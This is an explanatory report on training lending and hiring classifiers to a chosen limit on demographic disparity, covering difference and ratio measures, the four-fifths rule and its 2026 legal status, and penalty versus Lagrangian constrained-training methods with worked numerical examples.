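# Training a model to a chosen limit on demographic disparity

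## What a disparity tolerance is

A disparity tolerance is the largest gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions that a practitioner permits a predictive model to have. For instance, a bank with a tolerance of 0.05 will use a lending model only if its approval rates for men and women are within five percentage points of each other. The idea belongs to fair machine learning, the field that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people. A tolerance requires the rates to be close but not necessarily equal. Because it is a number, practitioners can include it directly in the mathematics of training.

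### Classifiers and training

The models in this report are binary classifiers, which use what a lender or employer knows about a person to make one of two predictions. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the standard set-up in the textbook chapter *Classification*. The known facts about an applicant, such as income and credit history, are the features X. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not, and is unknown when the lender decides. The classifier's prediction is Ŷ, and an applicant who receives the favourable prediction, Ŷ = 1, gets the loan. Most classifiers compute a score, a single number that rises with the estimated chance that Y = 1, and then compare it with a threshold. If the score is an accurate probability and both kinds of mistake cost the same, a threshold of 1/2 gives the fewest errors. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would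 set the threshold higher.

Training starts from past cases with known outcomes and a family of models that differ only in their parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. A loss function measures how bad each prediction was. One common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that gave repayment a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 if the borrower repaid and 2.30 if the borrower defaulted. The training algorithm searches for the θ with the lowest average loss over all cases.

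Nothing in that average refers to groups. A sensitive attribute S, such as sex or race, records which group a person belongs to. Deleting S from the features usually does not even out how the model treats the groups. Barocas and his co-authors point out that many features, each only slightly correlated with group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy, so a model without S can make much the same decisions. A practitioner who wants closer approval rates generally has to require them explicitly.

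### Parity and disparity

Demographic parity is the condition that every group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate. For two groups, A and B, it reads

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B),

where the bar means "among people with". The same condition also goes by the names independence, statistical parity and group fairness. It ignores the true outcome Y altogether, which has a cost. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that picks carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, hiring both at the same rate. The company satisfies parity, and the people it hired carelessly go on to build a worse record. A limit on the gap in rates therefore guarantees nothing about who within each group gets the job or the loan.

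Demographic disparity, D, measures the departure from parity:

D = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B).

A positive D favours group A and a negative D favours group B. If a lender approves 40% of applicants in group A and 28% in group B, D is 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger instead gives a ratio of 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1.

The disparity in this lender's model exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. To meet the tolerance, the lender can keep group A's rate at 40% and raise group B's to at least 35%, keep group B's at 28% and lower group A's to 33% or less, or change both. The tolerance does not determine which of these happens, so the lender can comply by approving more people or fewer.

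| Group A | Group B | D | Ratio | Within 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.70 | No |
| 40% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 33% | 28% | 0.05 | 0.85 | Yes |
| 30% | 34% | −0.04 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 6% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 90% | 84% | 0.06 | 0.93 | No |

The last two rows show that the difference and the ratio can rank models in opposite order. A tolerance of 0.05 on the difference allows a model that approves group A three times as often as group B, but rules out one whose rates are proportionally very close. *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics* (Yeh, Metevier and colleagues, 2024) derives that one minus the ratio equals the size of the difference divided by the larger rate. In the lending example that is 0.12/0.40 = 0.30. Since no rate exceeds 1, a ratio of at least 0.95 guarantees a difference of at most 0.05. A difference of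 at most 0.05 does not guarantee a ratio of at least 0.95, and the mismatch between the two measures is worst where favourable decisions are rare.

Yeh and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prefer the ratio unless they have a reason specific to their application not to. They also asked five sets of authors who had trained models with one of the two measures why they had chosen it. All five had used the difference, only because earlier work had. The ratio is similar to the four-fifths rule in American employment law, but the difference remains more common in work on constrained training.

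### The constrained problem

With D and a tolerance δ in hand, the task becomes an optimisation problem with a side condition. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021), in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, write it in essentially this form:

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ L(f_θ(x), y), subject to |D(θ)| ≤ δ.

Here L is the loss, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the sum runs over the N training cases. D(θ) is the share of group A in the training data that the model approves, minus the share of group B. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, pose the corresponding problem for a whole population. They seek the classifier with the lowest probability of error among all those whose disparity is no larger than a level fixed in advance. The practitioner wants to solve this population problem, but a computer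 can only work on the training-data version, and a model can meet the limit on the training data yet exceed it in the population.

The side condition rules out any model whose disparity is outside the limit, however accurate the model is. Among the models within the limit, only the loss matters, so a disparity of 0.01 is no better than 0.05 if both are within the limit. If disparity were instead added to the loss with a penalty weight, any increase in disparity would raise the quantity being minimized.

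The absolute value in the condition is shorthand for two one-sided limits, D ≤ δ and −D ≤ δ. Optimisers call a limit active when the solution lies exactly on it. Since D cannot equal both δ and −δ when δ is positive, at most one of the two can be active. The lender's unconstrained model has D = 0.12, so the relevant limit is D ≤ 0.05. The other limit prevents the model from favouring group B by more than five points, which it is far from doing. Bendekgey and Sudderth use this to simplify the problem. They check the sign of the unconstrained model's disparity, swap the group names if it is negative, and then work with a single upper limit. The other limit is still worth checking afterwards, because a crude correction can move D from 0.12 past zero to −0.08.

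A tolerance has an effect only when it is smaller than the disparity the model would have without it, so it makes sense to train without the constraint first. If the lender had chosen a tolerance of 0.15, the best model would be the same one as before, approving 40% and 28%. A tolerance of zero reduces the two limits to the single equation D = 0, which is demographic parity.

### Ceilings and targets

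People who ask for "a disparity of 0.05" may mean a ceiling, which allows any disparity up to 0.05 in size, or a target, which requires a disparity close to 0.05. The constrained problem above imposes a ceiling. A classifier that rejects every applicant has no disparity and so meets the ceiling, which is why the problem also has to minimize the loss.

Under good conditions, the loss also makes the two readings coincide. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the most accurate classifier possible within a given tolerance δ, assuming full knowledge of the population. The solution depends on a single number, t, which moves the two groups' approval thresholds in opposite directions. At t = 0 the classifier is the unconstrained optimum. As t moves away from zero in the direction that narrows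 the gap, the disparity never rises and the error rate never falls, so the best compliant classifier uses the smallest shift that brings the disparity down to δ. If scores vary smoothly across the population, so that the disparity has no jumps, it lands exactly on δ.

So a ceiling acts as a target when the unconstrained model exceeds it and the training algorithm finds the best model that complies. If either condition fails, meeting the ceiling and hitting the target are different. If the unconstrained disparity is 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.05, the model already meets the ceiling, and hitting the target would mean adding disparity on purpose. If the unconstrained disparity is 0.12 and training under the same limit stops at 0.01, the model meets the ceiling but has probably given up accuracy that the tolerance would have let it keep, which is called overshoot. In small datasets, D moves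 in steps as individual people cross the threshold, so there may be no model at exactly 0.05.

Some researchers want a fixed value. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, treat fairness conditions as equations and warn that loosening them into inequalities can change the solution in ways that are hard to predict. Their framework also lets a practitioner prescribe a rate for each group, say 35% for A and 30% for B. Such a target fixes the gap at 0.05 and also sets the level of approvals, which a ceiling leaves open. However, Yeh and colleagues knew of only one study that imposed exact equality, while most allowed some slack.

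The vocabulary is not consistent, so it helps to look at what an algorithm does with the number. In *PUFFLE* (Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues, 2024), a method for training a shared model without pooling the participants' data, the user sets a "target disparity". In the version that adjusts itself during training, the algorithm puts more weight on reducing disparity when the measured gap is above the target and less when it is below. This target is a ceiling in the terms used here, because nothing in the algorithm pushes a smaller gap up to it.

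### More than two groups

With three or more groups there are several gaps, and the practitioner has to choose which of them the tolerance applies to. Fairlearn, an open-source library for assessing and reducing unfairness in models, uses the largest gap between any two groups, which is the highest approval rate minus the lowest. In the worked example in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the model gives a favourable prediction to 3 of the 4 people in group a, 3 of the 6 in group b and 4 of the 8 in group c. The rates are 0.75, 0.50 and 0.50, so the disparity is 0.25 and the ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.67.

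A common alternative compares each group with everyone outside it. Corbucci and colleagues define disparity this way and take the largest value over groups and predictions. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025) sets a separate limit for every combination of group and predicted class, with the same tolerance for all of them. In the Fairlearn example, both methods give the same result, since the rate is 0.75 for group a and 0.50 for the other 14 people. Comparison with the rest is generally more lenient, because the rate for the rest is an average in which a well treated group can offset a badly treated one. For example, three equally large groups with rates of 30%, 35% and 40% have a largest pairwise gap of 0.10 but a largest gap against the rest of 0.075.

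A third option is to compare each group with the whole population, as Barthakur and Chamon do and Fairlearn allows. This is even more lenient, because the population includes the group being compared. In Fairlearn's example, 10 of the 18 people received the favourable prediction, a rate of 0.56, and group a's rate is 0.19 higher. The model would therefore meet a tolerance of 0.20 under this comparison but not under the other two. Even with two groups, a tolerance means little unless the comparison is stated. If the lender's groups are equally large, the overall approval rate is 34%, and each group's rate differs from it by only 0.06, although D is 0.12.

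### Other limits and other stages

The same constrained problem can limit other quantities instead of D. Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same rate of favourable predictions among people whose true outcome is favourable, such as applicants who would repay. Equalised odds also requires equal rates among people whose true outcome is unfavourable, so a tolerance applies to the larger of the two gaps. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the difference in average loss between groups.

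Developers can intervene to limit disparity before, during or after training. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by resampling some groups, and leaves the training procedure unchanged, but disparity can remain. In-processing, which includes constrained training, builds the limit into the search for θ. Barocas and colleagues note that this can give the most useful model but requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline. Post-processing changes a finished model's decisions, usually by moving its thresholds. It works even without access to the model's internals, but it commonly holds members of different groups to openly different standards. Zeng and colleagues designed one method for each stage, all meant to find the same classifier, the most accurate one whose disparity is within δ.

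## How much disparity to permit

Every method for enforcing a tolerance requires someone to choose a value of δ first. Setting δ to zero demands full demographic parity, but Bendekgey and Sudderth give four reasons for choosing a larger value. A useful model may be unable to reach exact parity, parity may greatly reduce accuracy, parity on the training data does not guarantee parity among new people, and some legal rules accept a gap. These reasons are all open to objection, and they justify tolerances of very different sizes.

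### Reasons to permit some disparity

Whether a useful model can achieve parity depends on which models the training algorithm can choose from. A model without access to group membership can change the groups' approval rates only by changing how it treats the other features. In a simple family of models, the only ones with equal rates may be those that approve everyone or reject everyone. A practitioner who wants a useful model from that family then has to permit some gap.

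In a finite sample, requiring exactly equal approval rates can force a model to approve everybody or nobody. Suppose the training data contain 101 people in group A and 100 in group B, and the model approves k people in group A and m in group B. Equal rates require k/101 = m/100, or 100k = 101m. Since 100 and 101 have no common factor greater than 1, k must be a multiple of 101, so the model must approve either nobody or everybody in both groups.

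However, approving 50 people in each group gives rates of 49.5% and 50%, a gap of half a percentage point. The arithmetic therefore justifies a tolerance of about 0.005, far below 0.05. The family of models is also a choice, and a larger family may contain a useful model with equal rates. A lender can usually bring the rates very close together by setting a separate threshold for each group, although the law may forbid separate thresholds.

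The argument from accuracy is more general. A tighter limit leaves fewer models to choose from, so the lowest achievable loss stays the same or rises. At some point, narrowing the gap by another percentage point may do more harm than good, because more borrowers default or the lender refuses more people who would have repaid. This assumes that the loss measures harm correctly. If the recorded outcomes are the decisions of prejudiced managers, a model can lose measured accuracy just by departing from the prejudice. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, consider limits on group outcomes particularly suitable when past decisions are biased in this way. They also found that accuracy often fell only slightly, so anyone relying on the argument from accuracy needs figures for the model in question.

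Bendekgey and Sudderth compared their approach with SearchFair, an earlier method that reached zero disparity on training photographs but could not guarantee it on test photographs. Because of this sampling error, nobody should promise exact parity among future applicants. Sampling error is a weak reason to choose a loose limit, however, because a lender that wants the gap among future applicants to stay below 0.05 needs to train to a limit smaller than 0.05 to leave a margin for error.

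Of the four reasons, only the legal one comes with a number. Bendekgey and Sudderth write that American hiring law requires the ratio of two groups' hiring rates to be at least 4/5, but the rule is less definite than they suggest.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule is part of the American law of disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel traces this liability to the Supreme Court's decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The employer in that case required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to job performance. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines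 on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain how employers should check their hiring practices.

The rule in Section 4D (EEOC, 2024) uses the ratio of each group's selection rate to that of the group with the highest rate. Federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a ratio above 0.8 as such evidence. Hiring rates of 40% and 28%, the same as the lender's approval rates, give a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold. Rates of 40% and 33% give a ratio of 0.825, which is above it.

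The rule holds only "generally" because the section lists exceptions in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's own conduct discouraged one group from applying. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, but the gap is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Whether the gap indicates adverse impact then depends on whether five percentage points matter in practice.

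A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants atypical. For example, an employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60. But if it picked eight of those 20 people at random, the split would be at least that uneven about 65% of the time. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies can look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

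The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement, and clearing it does not give an employer a safe harbour. Under section 3A, an employer that falls below it can generally keep a procedure despite its adverse impact by validating it, which means producing evidence that it predicts or measures job performance. Section 3B directs employers to use the less disparate of two procedures that are about equally valid, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 should switch to an equally valid test that would raise the ratio to 0.95.

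The rule also applies first to the whole selection process, and a model is often only one stage of it, so a limit on the model alone cannot ensure that the employer meets the rule. Suppose a screening model passes 50% of men and 45% of women, and interviewers then select 40% of the remaining men and 34% of the remaining women. The ratio of women's rate to men's is 0.90 at the first stage and 0.85 at the second, but the employer has selected 20% of all the men and 15.3% of all the women, a ratio of 0.765.

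### The rule's standing in late 2026

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against employment discrimination, has explicitly included disparate-impact liability since 1991. A claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Zafar and colleagues note that anti-discrimination law itself gives no formula for how large an impact must be; the four-fifths figure comes from the Guidelines. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how existing requirements may apply to AI selection tools.

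Federal agencies have since pulled back from disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard for schools, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission abandoned such cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

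On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent, and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. It reads Title VII as requiring an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Statistics on group outcomes can still be evidence of intentional discrimination. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling or a change in the statute.

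The EEOC now plans to withdraw the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records by race, sex and ethnicity needed to calculate a ratio. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan to rescind the Guidelines is under White House review. On the EEOC's timetable, the four-fifths rule remains in its regulations in early December 2026, but the agency has orders to give low priority to the cases the rule helps to identify.

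Withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal Title VII. Private claimants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims, as National Law Review notes, and the EEOC states in its entry that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Employers would lose an official method of defending a selection procedure, though courts might still find that method persuasive.

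Some states and cities are adding their own requirements, including audits of automated hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit and publication of the groups' selection ratios, but sets no minimum ratio. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit tools, to examine their data for possible bias. It sets no maximum disparity, so neither law supplies a value for δ.

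### Converting between ratios and differences

An employer that adopts the four-fifths rule as its standard cannot use 0.8 or 0.2 as its limit on D, because differences and ratios can rank models in opposite order. Selection rates of 8% and 3% are within a tolerance of 0.05, but their ratio of 0.375 fails the four-fifths rule. Rates of 85% and 75% differ by 0.10, which exceeds that tolerance, but their ratio of 0.88 passes.

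To find the matching δ, let h be the higher selection rate and l the lower. The four-fifths condition is l ≥ 0.8h, which rearranges to

h − l ≤ 0.2h.

The corresponding tolerance is therefore δ = 0.2h, one-fifth of the higher group's rate. If an employer knows only its overall selection rate r, it also needs the share p of applicants who belong to the higher-rate group. At the limit, where l = 0.8h,

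r = ph + (1 − p)(0.8h) = (0.8 + 0.2p)h, so δ = 0.2r / (0.8 + 0.2p).

With two equally large groups, p is 0.5 and δ is about 0.22r.

| Overall rate | Higher rate | Lower rate | δ matching a ratio of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 5% | 4% | 0.01 |
| 9% | 10% | 8% | 0.02 |
| 22.5% | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| 45% | 50% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 72% | 80% | 64% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

A tolerance of 0.05 matches the four-fifths rule only when the higher rate is 25%. It is more lenient than the rule below that rate and stricter above it. For the lender that approves 40% of group A, the four-fifths rule corresponds to a δ of 0.08.

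The conversion can fail during training, because training changes the rates. If the lender sets δ at 0.08 and the constrained model approves 30% of one group and 22% of the other, the difference is within the limit but the ratio is 0.73. Imposing the ratio directly is safer. The condition 0.8 × (rate for A) − (rate for B) ≤ 0, and the same condition with the groups swapped, together express the four-fifths rule without division. A constrained training method that can limit a difference in rates can usually handle this weighted difference too.

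With more than two groups, whether a model meets a ratio limit also depends on which groups are compared. Zafar and colleagues generalise the four-fifths rule to a "p%-rule", which compares each group with everyone outside it. If three equally large groups have rates of 30%, 35% and 40%, the lowest rate is 0.75 of the highest, which is below four-fifths. But it is exactly 0.80 of the 37.5% average for the other two groups, so the model passes an 80% rule in their version.

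### Two opposed criticisms

Some critics say that tolerances license discrimination. If 100,000 people from group B apply to a lender each year, a gap of five percentage points amounts to 5,000 loans. The constrained problem gives a lender within its tolerance no reason to reduce the gap further, even when it could do so without any loss. The lender could also refuse some group B applicants out of prejudice and remain within the limit.

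A limit on D need not be the lender's or employer's only obligation. Under Title VII, an employer may not reject a person because of race or sex, however small the resulting gap between groups. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. That test does not depend on the size of the gap, so a model with a disparity of 0.02 could still fail it.

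Zafar and colleagues offer a more technical reply. As they interpret business necessity, an employer may accept some disparate impact for the sake of performance, but only the least possible. They therefore reverse the constrained problem, fixing the acceptable loss and minimising disparity:

minimise over θ: |C(θ)|, subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) L(θ*).

L is the total training loss, θ* is the unconstrained model, and γ is the largest proportional increase in loss that the employer will accept. C, the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the model's decision boundary, is a proxy for disparity. If the unconstrained loss is 0.40, a γ of 0.05 allows a loss of up to 0.42. If γ is zero, the loss cannot increase, so training can reduce disparity only by choosing among models with the same loss as θ*.

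This version removes the incentive to stop at a permitted gap, at least as C measures it. It can also limit the loss separately for each person, which prevents training from narrowing the gap by taking approvals away from people who would otherwise have received them. But somebody still has to choose γ. The choice is now about how much performance the employer will give up, and the remaining disparity depends on the data.

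Other critics argue that demographic disparity is the wrong thing to limit when the groups differ in the outcome being predicted. Suppose 40% of applicants in group A and 28% in group B would repay a loan, and a lender could predict repayment perfectly. It would approve exactly those people, and D would be 0.12. To reach a tolerance of 0.05, for every 100 applicants in each group, it would have to refuse 7 in group A who would repay, approve 7 in group B who would default, or do some of each. If the groups were equally large, 3.5% of all its decisions would be wrong because of the limit.

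Zafar and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that where the true outcomes are known, those outcomes can explain unequal rates, and disparate impact may be a misleading measure. They suggest comparing the groups' error rates instead. The disagreement is therefore largely about the data. The criticism is strong if Y records whether a person repaid a loan. But if Y records whether a manager chose to hire someone, the difference between groups may itself result from discrimination, and parity is easier to defend. Even repayment data can be incomplete, because a lender only learns whether the people it approved repaid.

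A lender could try to satisfy both sides by setting δ to the groups' true difference in repayment, 0.12 in this example. The perfect model would then meet the limit. But the lender would need a reliable estimate of that difference, and an estimate from biased records would carry the same bias into δ.

The Office of Legal Counsel makes an objection that would apply at any tolerance. It argues that nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact on some group, and that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Its main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. On the Office's reasoning, training a hiring model to reduce a racial gap could be unlawful, even if the finished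 model does not take an applicant's race as an input. The Court's holding was narrower, resting on the city's lack of a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting disparate-impact liability.

### Who chooses the number

Bendekgey and Sudderth leave the tolerance δ to the user, and say that a domain expert must make a moral decision about which fairness criterion to apply. Choosing δ is also a moral decision, because it affects who gets a loan or a job and who is harmed by the model's mistakes. An engineer cannot settle either question through knowledge of optimisation.

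The closest evidence on how people choose a tolerance concerns how they choose a measure of disparity. The authors Yeh and colleagues asked had followed earlier work in choosing their measure. A tolerance can become customary in the same way, since a value like 0.05 is easy to copy from one project to another.

Choosing δ after seeing its consequences is better than adopting a customary value. Bendekgey and Sudderth train models across a range of settings and trace how accuracy changes with disparity. A lender could do the same, then show decision-makers each group's approval rate, the number of applicants affected and the expected defaults at several tolerances.

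That decision affects applicants, who may have no say in it. National Law Review suggests that employers analyse their workforce data through lawyers, under attorney-client privilege, to keep a candid self-assessment out of litigation. An employer that follows this advice when setting a tolerance may also keep it, and the reasons for it, from the people it affects.

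## A penalty weight and a stated limit

A lender that has chosen a tolerance still has to get the number into training. One option is to add disparity to the loss with a fixed weight and then train as usual:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ|D(θ)|.

Here L is the average loss over the training cases and λ is the penalty weight. The tolerance δ does not appear in the penalised objective, so a lender that uses a penalty picks λ, trains the model, and only then finds out how much disparity is left. Alternatively, the lender can state δ, as in the constrained problem, and let an algorithm find the weight.

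In *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, Wei and Niethammer (2020) observe that almost all methods that act during training use a penalty. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that a penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. Their case depends on whether any penalty weight produces the model the lender wants, and on how hard that weight is to find.

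### When the right weight exists

Suppose the lowest loss the lender can achieve at each disparity between 0 and 0.12 is

V(D) = 0.40 + 5(0.12 − D)².

The unconstrained model has a disparity of 0.12 and a loss of 0.40. With a tolerance of 0.05, the lender's lowest possible loss is 0.4245. If the lender uses a penalty instead, it minimises V(D) + λD, whose slope is λ − 10(0.12 − D). The slope is zero at D = 0.12 − λ/10, so a weight of 0.7 gives a disparity of 0.05 and the same model as the constrained problem.

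This works because the problem is convex, so the curve bends upwards everywhere. At the constrained solution, tightening the limit slightly would raise the loss by 0.7 per unit of disparity, and a weight of 0.7 would lower the penalty at the same rate. The total is therefore flat there, and a flat point on a convex curve is always its lowest. Ramirez and colleagues prove the general version in the same way. If the loss and the constrained quantity are both convex in the parameters, and a suitable multiplier exists, then the constrained solution also minimises the penalised objective when that multiplier is the penalty weight.

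The weight that does this is the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint. Barthakur and Chamon describe it as a measure of sensitivity, which in a well-behaved problem is the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit loosens. With a multiplier of 0.7, loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 would lower that loss by a little under 0.007. If the unconstrained model already meets the limit, the multiplier is zero.

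However, the lender needs the curve to calculate 0.7, and it does not know the curve before training. If the loss rose four times as fast, with 20 in place of 5 in the formula, a weight of 0.7 would leave a disparity of about 0.10, and reaching 0.05 would take a weight of 2.8. The right weight also depends on the units of the loss. Computing cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms instead of natural ones multiplies every loss by 1.44, so producing the same model would take a weight of 1.01 instead of 0.7.

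Finocchiaro (2023) shows how much the effect of a weight can vary between datasets in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*. She trained linear classifiers to minimize (1 − λ) times the loss plus λ times the size of the disparity, repeating each setting 30 times. On German lending data, changing λ made little difference to the disparity between people under 25 and everyone else. On heart disease data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, weights above about 0.3 tended to reduce both disparity and accuracy.

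Finocchiaro's explanation is that the favourable outcome was more likely than not in both age groups, at 73% and 58%, so a classifier would treat the average member of each group alike even without a penalty. In the heart data the two rates were 75% and 45%, on opposite sides of 50%, so the penalty had a difference in treatment to reduce. The same weight of 0.5 would therefore have quite different effects on the two datasets.

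### When no weight works

Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so there may be no right weight to find. Ramirez and colleagues demonstrate this with a problem in one variable, adapted from Degrave and Korshunova:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2.

Here cos x stands for the loss, sin x for the disparity, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, for the tolerance. As x increases, the loss falls and the disparity rises, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, x = arcsin ε. For ε = 0.6, x is about 0.64 and the loss is 0.8.

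With a fixed weight, the problem becomes minimising cos x + λ sin x. The second derivative of this sum is −cos x − λ sin x, which is negative throughout the interior of the interval. The graph is therefore an arch, and the lowest point of an arch is at one of its ends. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

- If λ is below 1, the minimum is at π/2. The disparity is 1, which breaks the limit.
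- If λ is above 1, the minimum is at 0. The disparity is 0, but the loss is 1 when 0.8 was available.
- If λ is exactly 1, the two ends tie, and neither is the constrained solution.

Setting λ to the true multiplier does not help. For ε = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.75. The slopes of the two terms cancel at the constrained solution, but the sum there is 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25, its highest value on the interval.

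The same thing can happen when a lender chooses among a few models. Suppose one has a disparity of 0.12 and a loss of 0.40, another has 0.05 and 0.44, and a third has 0 and 0.45. A lender that tolerates a disparity of up to 0.05 should choose the second, but no penalty weight selects it, because weights below about 0.42 select the model with the most disparity and higher weights select the model with none. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) constructs a similar case with three decision policies, none of which is worse than another on every measure, and a weighted sum finds only two of them.

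Wei and Niethammer give the general rule that minimising a weighted sum of error and unfairness can reach the convex parts of the curve of best available trade-offs, but not its dents. They propose minimising the larger of the two weighted quantities instead, a technique called Chebyshev scalarisation, which can reach every point on the curve. But the user still has to supply weights and can't directly request a disparity of, say, 0.05. In their experiments, many different weights produced nearly identical models.

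The cosine example proves that there may be no right weight, but it has only one parameter, and large models may behave better. Barthakur and Chamon show that the penalised and constrained problems nearly agree when the family of models is rich enough and the data are spread smoothly, with no single combination of features making up a noticeable share of the population. A rich model can act like one simple model for some people and like another for the rest, so it can achieve trade-offs between loss and disparity that the simple models alone cannot. In the lending example, using the model with the most disparity for a representative 5/12 of applicants and the model with none for the others would give a disparity of 0.05 and a loss of about 0.43, lower than the 0.44 of the model that no weight could select.

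*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a related lemma by Menon and Williamson, in which a demographic parity constraint is equivalent to a penalised problem for some λ. Neither result gives the value of λ. Barthakur and Chamon note that even at the right weight, the penalised problem can have several solutions, some of which break the limit. In the lending example, the critical weight is about 0.42. At that weight, the mixture and the two models it combines all have the same penalised loss, so training could still end with a disparity of 0.12.

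### Updating the weight during training

Lagrangian methods keep the weight but let it change in response to the disparity. For the single limit D ≤ δ, they solve

minimise over θ, maximise over λ ≥ 0: L(θ) + λ(D(θ) − δ).

The expression being optimised is the Lagrangian, and this problem is equivalent to the constrained one. If a given model's disparity is above δ, the bracket is positive and increasing λ makes the total arbitrarily large, so the minimisation rules that model out. If the disparity is below δ, the bracket is negative, so the maximising λ is zero and only the loss remains. Minimising over θ therefore picks the model with the lowest loss among those within the limit.

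Gradient descent-ascent is a simple way to look for a solution. It starts with λ at zero and alternates between two updates, here in the order that Ramirez and colleagues use:

1. Measure the disparity of the current model and replace λ with λ + η(D − δ), or with zero if that is negative.
2. Change θ by a small step that reduces L + λD, using the new λ.

The number η is the multiplier's step size. When disparity is above the limit, λ rises, and the next model update puts more weight on reducing disparity. λ falls when disparity is below the limit, which gives the loss relatively more weight. Setting η to zero would leave λ at its starting value, so a fixed penalty is a special case of this method.

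The lender's curve V(D) can illustrate the updates. For simplicity, we can treat D as the model's only adjustable number, starting at 0.12. The tolerance is 0.05, η is 5, and the step size for the model is 0.05. In the first update, the disparity exceeds the tolerance by 0.07, so λ becomes 5 × 0.07 = 0.35. The slope of the penalised loss at D = 0.12 is then 0.35, so D falls by 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.0175, to about 0.103.

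| Update | Excess over δ | New λ | New D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.35 | 0.103 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.61 | 0.081 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.77 | 0.062 |

By the third update λ has passed 0.7, the value that solves the problem, because D lags behind changes in λ. In the next update λ reaches 0.83 and D drops just below 0.05. After that λ starts to fall. D falls to about 0.042 and then rises again, and eventually λ settles at 0.7 and D at 0.05. The lender set the tolerance and two step sizes, and the algorithm computed the weight.

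A limit on the absolute value of D needs a multiplier for each of its two sides. When δ is positive, at most one side can be active, so at least one multiplier ends at zero.

On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues found that plain multiplier updates either oscillate or get stuck at an endpoint, while damped updates reached arcsin ε at every tolerance they tested. So a Lagrangian method can find solutions that no fixed weight can, but its simplest version may not find them.

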